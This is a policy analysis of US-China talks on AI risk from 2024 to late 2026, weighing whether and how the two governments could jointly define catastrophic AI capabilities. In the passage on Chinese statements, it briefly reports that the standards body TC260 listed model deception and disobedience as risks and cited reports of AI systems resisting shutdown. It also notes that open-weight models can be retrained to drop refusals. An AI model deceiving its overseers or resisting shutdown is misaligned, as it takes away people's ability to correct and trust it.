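# Defining catastrophic AI capabilities with China: who takes part, what the definition must contain, and whether it can be agreed

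## What the United States and China have agreed about dangerous AI

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence, and to open a line on which each could warn the other of serious AI incidents. In November President Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping would also set up "joint guardrails". Neither government has published a text that names the dangers these arrangements are for, so officials cannot tell from the public record whether a particular AI model falls under them.

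A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Most of what such a model does is harmless, but governments worry about catastrophic capabilities, which are those that could materially contribute to mass death or very large damage, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon. By May 2026 the American company Anthropic had withheld its model Mythos from the public so that hackers could not exploit it, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Analysts expected AI-designed bioweapons, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons to worry the leaders of both the United States and China.

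### The terms

A threshold is the stated level of capability at which a model counts as dangerous and some duty begins, such as testing it further or telling another government. A red line is a threshold that must not be crossed. Sun Chenghao uses "red line" in this sense in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so China and the United States have to find red lines that both can accept.

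Uplift is how much more a person or group can do with a model than with the other tools they have. It depends on the user as much as on the model. A model that explains textbook virology gives a trained virologist almost no uplift, but may give a beginner a little. Safeguards are measures that stop users from reaching a dangerous capability, such as refusals, filters and limits on who gets access. The bluntest safeguard is to hold back the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

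Safeguards are most reliable when the developer keeps the model on its own machines. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter it, and a determined user can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. A threshold could be based on what a model is able to do or on what it will do with its safeguards on, but the second measure gives little assurance about an open-weight model.

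Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1, and talks between experts who do not speak for their governments Track 2. Chinese and American experts have kept meeting in Track 2 through the worst of the rivalry. According to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), their subjects include AI-enabled cyber threats, biological risks, the clarification of terminology, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Some of the work on vocabulary has therefore already begun in Track 2, but none of it appears in the official record, which covers only Track 1.

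Two governments can promise to prevent risks together and mean different things, because the promise doesn't constrain either of them until someone has to judge a particular model. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken mostly of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, while Xi speaks of keeping AI under human control. Suppose a Chinese laboratory releases an open-weight model that is good at breaking into computer networks. An American official could call that proliferation to criminals, while a Chinese official could call it an ordinary software release and add that no one has lost control of the model. Both positions would be consistent with everything their governments had published.

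### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024 to May 2026

The United States and China held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The talks followed from a consensus that the two heads of state had reached in San Francisco the previous November (Sun and Zhang 2024, *Keeping the genie bottled*). The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the ministries and agencies that handle technology. Accounts of the meeting suggest that the two teams had come to discuss different things. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

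According to the readouts, American officials raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the meeting produced no joint statement and no specific project. The American government publicly described the meeting as "candid and constructive," and the Chinese government described it as "in-depth, professional, and constructive."

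At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is the most precise agreement the two countries have reached, because it specifies both a decision and who must make it. But it covers only how the two states use AI in their own arsenals. It does not address what a commercial model might enable its users to do, so it would not help anyone write a threshold for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

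Official talks on AI risk then stopped for about two years. They resumed when Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry, said that the two leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had made no formal announcement by then, according to Geopolitechs, so the evidence of American agreement came from interviews.

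There was already disagreement about how ambitious the talks should be. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors. Asked about guardrails on Fox News, Trump said that "we want to have some guardrails", but that it was hard to propose any while the two countries were competing. The Chinese announcement did not specify the talks' scope. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* contrasted Bessent's narrow aim with a remark by Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, that the two sides should "check brakes before setting off", which could cover a much wider range of safety questions.

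Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to happen and were part of a trade negotiation. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two governments had already held their first AI talks in Geneva, so this was the first dialogue only under the trade mechanism. At the pre-summit trade consultations, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

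### The September texts side by side

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late on the last evening, and the Chinese government published its own list of outcomes the next day, which appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Each document has three short sentences on the dialogue and the channel, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both passages. The two passages are so similar that one was probably drafted from the other, or both from a common text.

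| Point | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning line | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
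| Name of the technology | The two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement in the list |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

In both passages, the two countries agree to "exchange views". Neither passage obliges anyone to test a model, hold one back, or disclose test results. The channel is a more concrete promise, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be grave enough for the channel and what kind of notification each side would give. The American proposal before the summit required at least that an incident threaten national security. The published sentences omit this criterion, so on paper the channel could cover anything from a chatbot outage to an autonomous cyberattack.

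The Chinese list also includes a separate commitment by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Neither text connects this commitment to the AI channel.

The leaders' statements around the summit do not fill the gaps. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House on 24 September that both countries had a responsibility to keep the development of AI under human control. After the visit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China while America led, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House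 Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as reported by Stan.

### What "super intelligence" means in these texts

In the American texts "super intelligence", or SI, is simply the Trump administration's name for AI. It does not mark a level of capability. Trump's explanation was that "artificial" suggests something fake. The State Department instructed diplomats to use the new term in all communications, according to an email described in Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία*, and an executive order of 29 September extended the usage to the whole executive branch. (The wording of that order is available here only through a quotation by Nordangård, in *Donald Trump and World Economic Forum are externalizing the Superintelligence (SI)*, a personal newsletter whose commentary goes well beyond the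 order itself.)

The word is a problem because it already had a meaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in the 1990s as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and researchers have since used the word for machines that do not yet exist. Business Today's *What is ‘super intelligence’?* notes that the administration has not given its own definition.

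The White House made China's acceptance of the term sound clearer than it is. According to the translation in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said that Beijing "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording". Reuters shortened this, in the version carried by NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue*, to say that Beijing valued Washington's use of the term. The fuller translation is the better guide. China can respect the US wording without adopting it, and the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

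This disagreement over names matters mainly when someone drafts a definition. The administration's usage makes any AI incident an "SI incident", while the older, academic usage covers only incidents involving a machine that surpasses people at nearly everything. No incident to date would qualify under the academic usage. A shared text would have to state which meaning applies or avoid the term.

### November 2026: a speech, a meeting and two claims

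Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two governments to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control. He also confirmed the plan for a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing before release was not in the September texts, and it is the closest any official has come to the subject of capabilities. Bessent did not discuss which dangers the tests should look for, which has to be decided before testing can begin. He also warned his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries.

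Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside that year's APEC summit. According to the Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) took from Xinhua, Xi called on both countries to "strengthen communication and coordination" against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always stays under human control. The account includes no corresponding remark by Trump on AI and does not mention guardrails or military decisions. At the summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he acknowledged that "we have to watch it".

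Then, on 20 November, with both men back in Washington, came two larger claims.

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but his descriptions of the agreement, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, do not match. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which would include a drone choosing a target. In another, AI should not carry out "major military actions" autonomously, which might not cover that case. The agreement he described applies to far more than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it requires less. The 2024 understanding was about human control, whereas Bessent's word was "involved", which could describe a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds.

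The military understanding also does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, VOA reported, so for now it is best treated as one official's report of a conversation. China has said publicly that AI must remain under human control, which is compatible with what Bessent described, but this is a general principle that Xi had already voiced in September, and it does not mention armed forces. There is also some reason for caution about how far Beijing would go. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He thought the principle was sound and wanted clear limits on which decisions must be left to humans.

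Trump himself made the second claim. "So, President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails," he told reporters at the White House, after remarking that the technology "may be too super". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), no details followed about what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them, or how they would apply. This was a change of tone, since he had ruled out brakes eight weeks earlier. The two positions may be compatible, because he and Kratsios have objected mostly to global rules, and guardrails for "the two of us" would be bilateral. But he was announcing an intention, and the Chinese account of the meeting does not confirm it.

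Bessent's CNBC interview also shows how far apart the two sides could be on what such guardrails are for. He argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. A definition that Beijing could sign would have to describe the danger by what a model can do, regardless of who built it.

### Whether the November session took place

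Both September texts promised a further exchange, and the Chinese version said it would take place in November. A search of news coverage from 12 November on found no report that officials had held one apart from the leaders' meeting, though the latest coverage it found dates from about 24 November. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed the talks as due and noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

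The lack of reports is only weak evidence. November was not over, and officials could have met without announcing it. But Chinese state media had reported the September talks on AI within about a day, so another substantial session would probably have been reported too. The two governments may also regard the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Bessent had said in his speech that the meeting would advance the dialogue, and the American phrase "by November" is consistent with that reading.

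The "US-China Political Dialogue" that Beijing hosted on 12 November had no announced connection with the AI talks, though it could easily be mistaken for the missing session. The head of the Communist Party's International Department spoke there to American political and business figures. Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026) describes the event's theme as relations in the Asia-Pacific.

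The next scheduled occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Reuters expects Trump and Xi to meet for the fourth time in 2026. No published plan puts the guardrails or the incident channel on the agenda. The G20 as a whole is unlikely to take up either, because the United States, the host, has asked the group not to govern AI. Any text from Miami would more likely come from the two leaders' own meeting.

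## Deciding whether the Chinese government should take part

American officials could define a catastrophic capability without China's agreement by settling a text with their allies, publishing it, and inviting China to sign later. Trump's promise of "joint guardrails" suggests some role for Chinese officials, but he has not said whether they would help to write the definition. Some American critics expect China to break any promise it makes, and some Chinese commentators suspect that the US government uses safety proposals to hold China back.

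### Why include Beijing

The basic reason for the Chinese government to take part is that the worst harms would not stay in one country. McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on the National Security Council under Biden, accepts this in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, even though he expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith. He writes that if a non-state actor used an AI model to develop a biological weapon, the result could be catastrophic for both the United States and China, and that such risks will require cooperation over the long term.

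The damage from a cyberattack can spread through trade as well as through networks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cite two academics who argue that an attack shutting down much of China's manufacturing would have global effects like those of the COVID pandemic. So the United States has reason to care what AI models could do to Chinese factories, even if American factories are not threatened.

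A framework without China would restrain only its members. Brookings notes that China was left out of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments launched in November 2024 to develop shared approaches to testing. Chinese laboratories would therefore not have to respect any threshold the network's members agreed. McGuire puts China about eight months behind the United States. On that estimate, a capability that American laboratories agreed to withhold in January could appear in a Chinese model by September. American restraint would only delay the capability, but the delay would be useful because defenders can patch a lot of software in eight months.

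Rivalry also gives each country a reason not to slow down. Trump has insisted that regulating AI would help China to lead, according to KJZZ, and such arguments work well in Washington. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. McGuire thinks the fear of falling further behind drives Beijing's priorities in much the same way. If both governments applied the same definition, and each could see the other doing so, each would have less of an excuse not to slow down.

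How much Chinese participation matters depends on what duties the definition triggers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates ask for would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. If that is roughly right, the United States can adopt ordinary testing and reporting duties without losing much ground, even if China does not adopt them. Chinese participation matters more for duties that would slow companies down more, such as holding back their best model for months.

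### What Chinese statements about control prove

Supporters of talks often point out that Chinese leaders already worry about losing control of AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* collects many of their statements. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in 2025 against "reckless competition among countries".

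An advocate selected the memo's entries, and some are weaker evidence than others. In his remark, Premier Li Qiang calls for a global governance framework but does not mention loss of control. Several of the most alarming quotations come from Yi Zeng and Xue Lan, experts whose words don't commit the government to anything. The officials were mostly addressing international audiences, and several asked for rules made through the United Nations. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) see this diplomacy as a campaign to influence norms and standards that are still taking shape.

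A September 2026 document from TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, is better evidence because it is technical guidance rather than a speech. In it, TC260 warned that AI's development might move beyond human control, listed deception and disobedience among the risks of models, and discussed industry reports of systems resisting shutdown. TC260 would not need that level of detail if it only wanted to please foreign diplomats.

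Still, none of these statements specifies what China would be willing to give up. They make it likely that a Chinese delegation could sign a definition that includes loss of control without contradicting its own leaders. They are much weaker evidence that the Chinese government would delay a competitive Chinese model that met the definition.

Discussing a risk in detail with Chinese officials is an easy way to learn more about how seriously they take it. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes this approach in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He argues that Americans can't simply believe officials who say they take a risk "very seriously", but that a detailed conversation often makes clear whether they have put real thought and effort into the problem. Officials who can explain how they test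 for a capability have probably thought about it more than those who can only quote Xi Jinping.

### Whether Beijing would keep its word

McGuire claims that China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments, but he cites no examples in his essay. The claim needs to be checked against specific cases.

The closest precedent is the cyber understanding of September 2015. During Xi's state visit to Washington, he and President Obama promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The promise covered theft meant to give companies a commercial advantage, but not ordinary spying on governments and armed forces. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable.

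What happened afterwards is less clear than that verdict. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported a steep fall in network intrusions by the China-based groups it tracked. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, and FireEye thought Xi's military reforms and American action against Chinese hackers had contributed. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign in association with China's Ministry of State Security. The Chinese foreign ministry called the accusations fabricated and said the government had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets.

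China may have broken this promise, or kept it until relations soured in the 2018 trade war, or the promise may never have changed much. The wording makes it hard to tell which, because an investigator who traces an intrusion to a Chinese intelligence officer still has to show that the purpose was to help a company. Both governments had agreed to a test that depended on intent, and neither could prove intent to the other's satisfaction. A definition of catastrophic capability would be easier to apply if it depended on what a model can do rather than on what anyone meant to do with it.

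The US State Department's annual reports on arms control compliance raise a similar problem. Recent editions say that China has carried out biological activities with potential weapons applications, and that Washington lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated its past biological weapons programme, as the Biological Weapons Convention requires. China says it never had one. The 2020 edition raised concerns about whether activity at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site met the American "zero-yield" standard, under which even a very small nuclear explosion counts as a test.

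Beijing rejects these findings, saying that it has fulfilled its obligations under the convention and kept its moratorium on nuclear testing, and that the United States has blocked talks on a protocol for verifying the convention since 2001. The complaint about verification is fair, though it doesn't answer the specific concerns. The State Department speaks for a rival government and relies partly on secret intelligence, and its findings on biology are closer to suspicions than to proof of a violation. The record is a good reason not to rely on unverified Chinese promises about biology, but it doesn't show that China breaks every agreement it makes.

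Crisis lines have a mixed record too. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line between the two militaries, and the Chinese side did not connect the call, according to ChinaTalk. But Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, point to the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. They conclude that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow, and both sides see some value in it.

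The compliance objection applies to some commitments far more than others. Brookings argues that the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons did not depend on trust, because each side thought it wise to keep humans in control whatever the other did. A shared description of dangerous capabilities is closer to that statement than to an arms treaty. China could interpret the description dishonestly, but it could not gain a military advantage by "violating" it. The objection becomes serious once the definition obliges a government to hold back a model, because then one side can gain by cheating. How to detect cheating is a separate problem.

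### Stalling, leaks and censorship

McGuire also thinks that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get American technology, and cites Chinese complaints about export controls at Geneva in 2024. But American negotiators can refuse to discuss chips, and Sheehan would have them walk away if chips were all that Chinese officials cared about. Another worry is that China will use the talks to gain time. Talking does not slow American laboratories down, so China would gain time only if Washington postponed measures it would otherwise take. Both risks therefore depend on what American officials give up to keep the talks going.

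Sharing information about dangerous models carries a more direct risk. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and thought a channel would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. Sheehan accepts that working out how to test for a capability can be close to working out how to build it. He would weigh each exchange, and he thinks a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. If a technical exchange looked too dangerous, officials could instead talk about their broader approaches to testing.

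Test results are more sensitive than methods. If the United States told China that a certain model could break into power grids, it would be describing a weapon as well as a hazard. A definition doesn't require sharing results. The two governments could agree on what counts as dangerous, test their own models separately, and keep the results private, though each would then have less evidence that the other was testing honestly.

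Beijing might also stretch the definition to cover political speech. Sheehan notes that China's early AI rules were about controlling how AI creates and spreads information online. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS at Tsinghua University, includes "coordinated responses to AI-generated disinformation and deepfakes" among the possible areas of cooperation in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Nothing in her article suggests that she has censorship in mind. But Chinese and American officials would disagree about what counts as disinformation, and if the definition included it, Beijing could argue that a model that criticises the Communist Party should be treated as a security incident.

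American drafters can reduce this risk with a closed list of capabilities, each tied to deaths or physical and economic damage on a very large scale. Some Chinese experts also want narrow limits. According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong, deputy director of an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, warned in May that AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange as security matters. She presumably had American restrictions in mind, but a closed list would guard against either government defining security too broadly.

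### What Chinese experts object to

*Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026), an article republished by Fudan University, supports cooperation that is reciprocal, limited in scope, and open to countries beyond the two AI powers. Cai's main objection is to giving China a passive place in frameworks for risk assessment, technology review or compliance that are "defined unilaterally by the US", which she says China will not accept. If she reflects official thinking, writing a text with allies and inviting China later would probably fail, even if Chinese experts agreed with every line. Her demand for openness also counts against a definition that only two governments may amend.

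Cai does not ask for looser rules on biological weapons or cyberattacks. In the same article, she says guardrails include incident reporting, compatible technical standards, and "boundaries around high-risk uses", a list that Fudan University also reproduces. Her boundaries apply to uses, while most American discussion of thresholds concerns what a model can do. This difference isn't a refusal, but a drafter would have to resolve it.

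In May, Xiao called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and asked for "narrow, issue-specific areas" where both sides clearly share the risk. In September she named misuse by non-state actors as the most promising area, starting with cyberattacks and biology, and suggested voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities, which are already a kind of definition. But by then her agenda had grown to include fraud, child protection and employment, which shows how quickly a narrow dialogue can widen.

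She criticizes both governments. Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks while it expands sanctions and export controls. Beijing asks for substantive technical talks but has not publicly set out a clear agenda, so the United States shapes most of the proposed topics. If Chinese officials dislike American definitions, they could publish their own proposal, but so far they have not.

A harsher Chinese view is that talk of AI safety serves to contain China. According to a column in Jewish World Review, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, has warned that the talks could become another attempt to hold back China's technology. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) gives the background to this suspicion, describing nearly a decade of growing US pressure, from the first Trump administration's blacklisting of the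 telecoms company Huawei to recent reports that Washington has considered banning Chinese models outright.

American officials have given this view some support. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) highlights Bessent's remark that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" on AI models and then spread them to the world. In Lawder (2026), *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent attributes Beijing's interest in guardrails to the American lead in AI.

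Whether a shared definition would hold China back depends on what happens when a model meets it. If developers must then add safeguards, the burden would fall first on American companies, because their models would usually reach the threshold first. If further development is banned, the country that is ahead when the ban begins could keep its lead for as long as the ban lasts. Chinese negotiators therefore have good reason to accept a safeguards requirement and to be suspicious of a ban.

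### How ambitious the agreement should be

Much of the disagreement over including China is about how much to ask of it. In their Brookings commentary, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander want technical experts from the two governments to meet regularly and share how they assess and reduce a short list of risks, without negotiating or trading concessions. They would put off red lines until the two sides had built a minimum of trust.

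Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and contact between them would help both do this better. Binding agreements would be a bonus. He says in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that coordination is unlikely to take the form of "We do X because you've promised to do it too". This approach is close to the Brookings position, and MacCarthy and Schonander endorse it, but Sheehan puts more weight on what each government does at home.

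Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, is more ambitious. According to Brookings, he thinks the dialogue could produce a crisis-management mechanism with agreed red lines on AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological dangers, military systems that escalate a conflict on their own, model theft, and the use of AI by non-state actors. Only some of these are capabilities. Model theft, for example, is something a person or a state does, and the stolen model need not be dangerous. A drafter who started from Triolo's list would have to separate rules about models from rules about conduct.

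McGuire's goal is mutual constraints on what the United States and China develop, but he doesn't think they are achievable now. Brookings obscures this by presenting constraints as a goal he sets for the dialogue. In his own essay, McGuire says that China is very unlikely to accept meaningful limits while it believes it can catch up, and that any agreement would be impossible to verify. He wants a dialogue limited to safety, and constraints only after the United States has widened its lead.

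| Approach | What the governments would do | What the definition would need |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of practices (Brookings) | Compare risks, tests and safeguards | A common list of dangers and common terms, with no threshold |
| Parallel action (Sheehan) | Each tests and restrains its own models for its own reasons | Descriptions close enough for each side to recognise what the other is testing for; each could set its own threshold |
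| Agreed red lines (Triolo, as described by Brookings) | Treat certain events or capabilities as unacceptable | One threshold for each danger, and a rule on who decides that a model or a state has crossed it |
| Mutual constraints (McGuire) | Limit their own development on condition that the other does too | Thresholds that both can measure, a means of checking, and a procedure for disputes |

Some Americans would engage with China but not negotiate red lines. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels, but warns against letting finance ministries negotiate binding commitments and "verifiable metrics" so that a summit has something to show. The warning applies here because Treasury Secretary Bessent has been the main American voice on the dialogue. But it conflicts with the need for a precise definition. Without some measurable content,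 the two sides could agree on the wording and still disagree about which models meet it.

Parallel action looks like the most sensible starting point. It needs a definition specific enough to guide testing, and it doesn't fail if one government cheats. It also leaves room for more ambitious cooperation later. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published before the September talks, proposed that the two sides first find a way to define urgent safety concerns, and that they also explore slowing development. But under parallel action, each government may set its threshold so high that it doesn't inconvenience its own companies. Sheehan himself says parallel action might not be enough.

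### The quarrel over chips

Hardly anyone in this debate proposes a straight trade of American chips for Chinese safety measures. Brookings wants export controls kept off the agenda so that safety talks don't become a tool for limiting Chinese models. McGuire also wants them kept off, but to prevent the talks from being used to loosen the controls. Sheehan argues against a trade because, in his view, making AI safe takes sustained effort, and a government that sees this work as a concession to a foreign power will do it badly.

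Chinese analysts find the separation harder to accept. The Fudan analysis calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. It also explains why even permission to buy chips can cause offence. Around the May summit, the US Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, up to 75,000 each. But American rules gave the US government a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. The analysis says China is unlikely to accept such conditional approval as a substitute for fair market access.

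McGuire would use the controls to pressure China into agreeing to limits on AI models. He estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year, and that closing the loopholes in the controls could widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He argues that, with a gap that large, Beijing would accept limits on its own models to get limits on American ones, and would comply because it would fear being caught and facing retaliation.

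McGuire's own evidence weakens this argument. He reports that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and believe that the Soviet Union declined partly because of its concessions to Washington. People who believe that would be more suspicious of an agreement offered by a rival with a growing lead, and might respond by investing more in chips and models. The export controls may also do less than he expects. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that they will not by themselves prevent China from developing advanced AI. According to The Wire China, the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who supported the controls in 2023, now argues that they have failed.

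On 16 November 2026, just before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened the controls with a rule on remote access by Chinese companies, which can rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other restricted countries, more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion. Officials will review applications case by case,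 according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

The timing was very provocative. The rule took effect on 19 November, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed the work, according to The Vanguard USA. Bessent's Treasury was therefore behind both the new restrictions and much of the AI diplomacy. Two months earlier, Xiao had asked both governments to avoid new restrictions immediately before a dialogue.

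The summit went ahead anyway, and Trump announced the joint guardrails the next day. He also said that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would not mind selling none, but that China would then make its own. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that the leaders reached their understanding on military AI while Washington was tightening its restrictions. This is some evidence that the two governments can keep the chip dispute separate from safety talks. The evidence is limited because leaders can exchange general assurances more easily than experts can agree on a threshold, and no one has reported a meeting of the experts since the rule came out.

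The rule is a reason for drafters to avoid using computing power as the measure of danger. The US government already uses computing power to limit Chinese companies' AI development, and Chinese negotiators would probably see a safety threshold based on it as another export control.

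## Deciding which Chinese laboratories and firms should take part

If the Chinese government helps write the definition, it will need advice from people who know what Chinese models can do. Most of them work at about ten companies, some state-backed laboratories and a few small testing groups, and few are diplomats. The organisations that have written most about catastrophic risk generally don't own the strongest models, and the companies that do can't make promises for anyone else.

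### Who controls the models and who can make rules

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and the phone maker Xiaomi train large models and decide whether to publish the weights. Because each company's own managers approve its releases, it could keep a promise about them without waiting for a law, or drop it just as easily. At DeepSeek the decision rests largely with the founder, Liang Wenfeng, who owns 67.4% of the company, according to Ynet's *גם בסין מתחילים לדאוג*. Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and Zhipu have public shareholders, who may object if a rival wins customers by releasing a stronger model.

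Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, trains its own models, but its work on risk matters more here. With Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, it published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0. DeepSeek's new release policy refers to that framework's red-line categories, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The laboratory can therefore supply wording that at least one leading company already uses, though it cannot make the others use it.

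The China AI Safety and Development Association has even less control over models. Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, launched it in early 2025 as a counterpart to the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. It could host meetings and gather Chinese comments on a draft, but it is a coalition, not a regulator, so its signature would not bind Alibaba.

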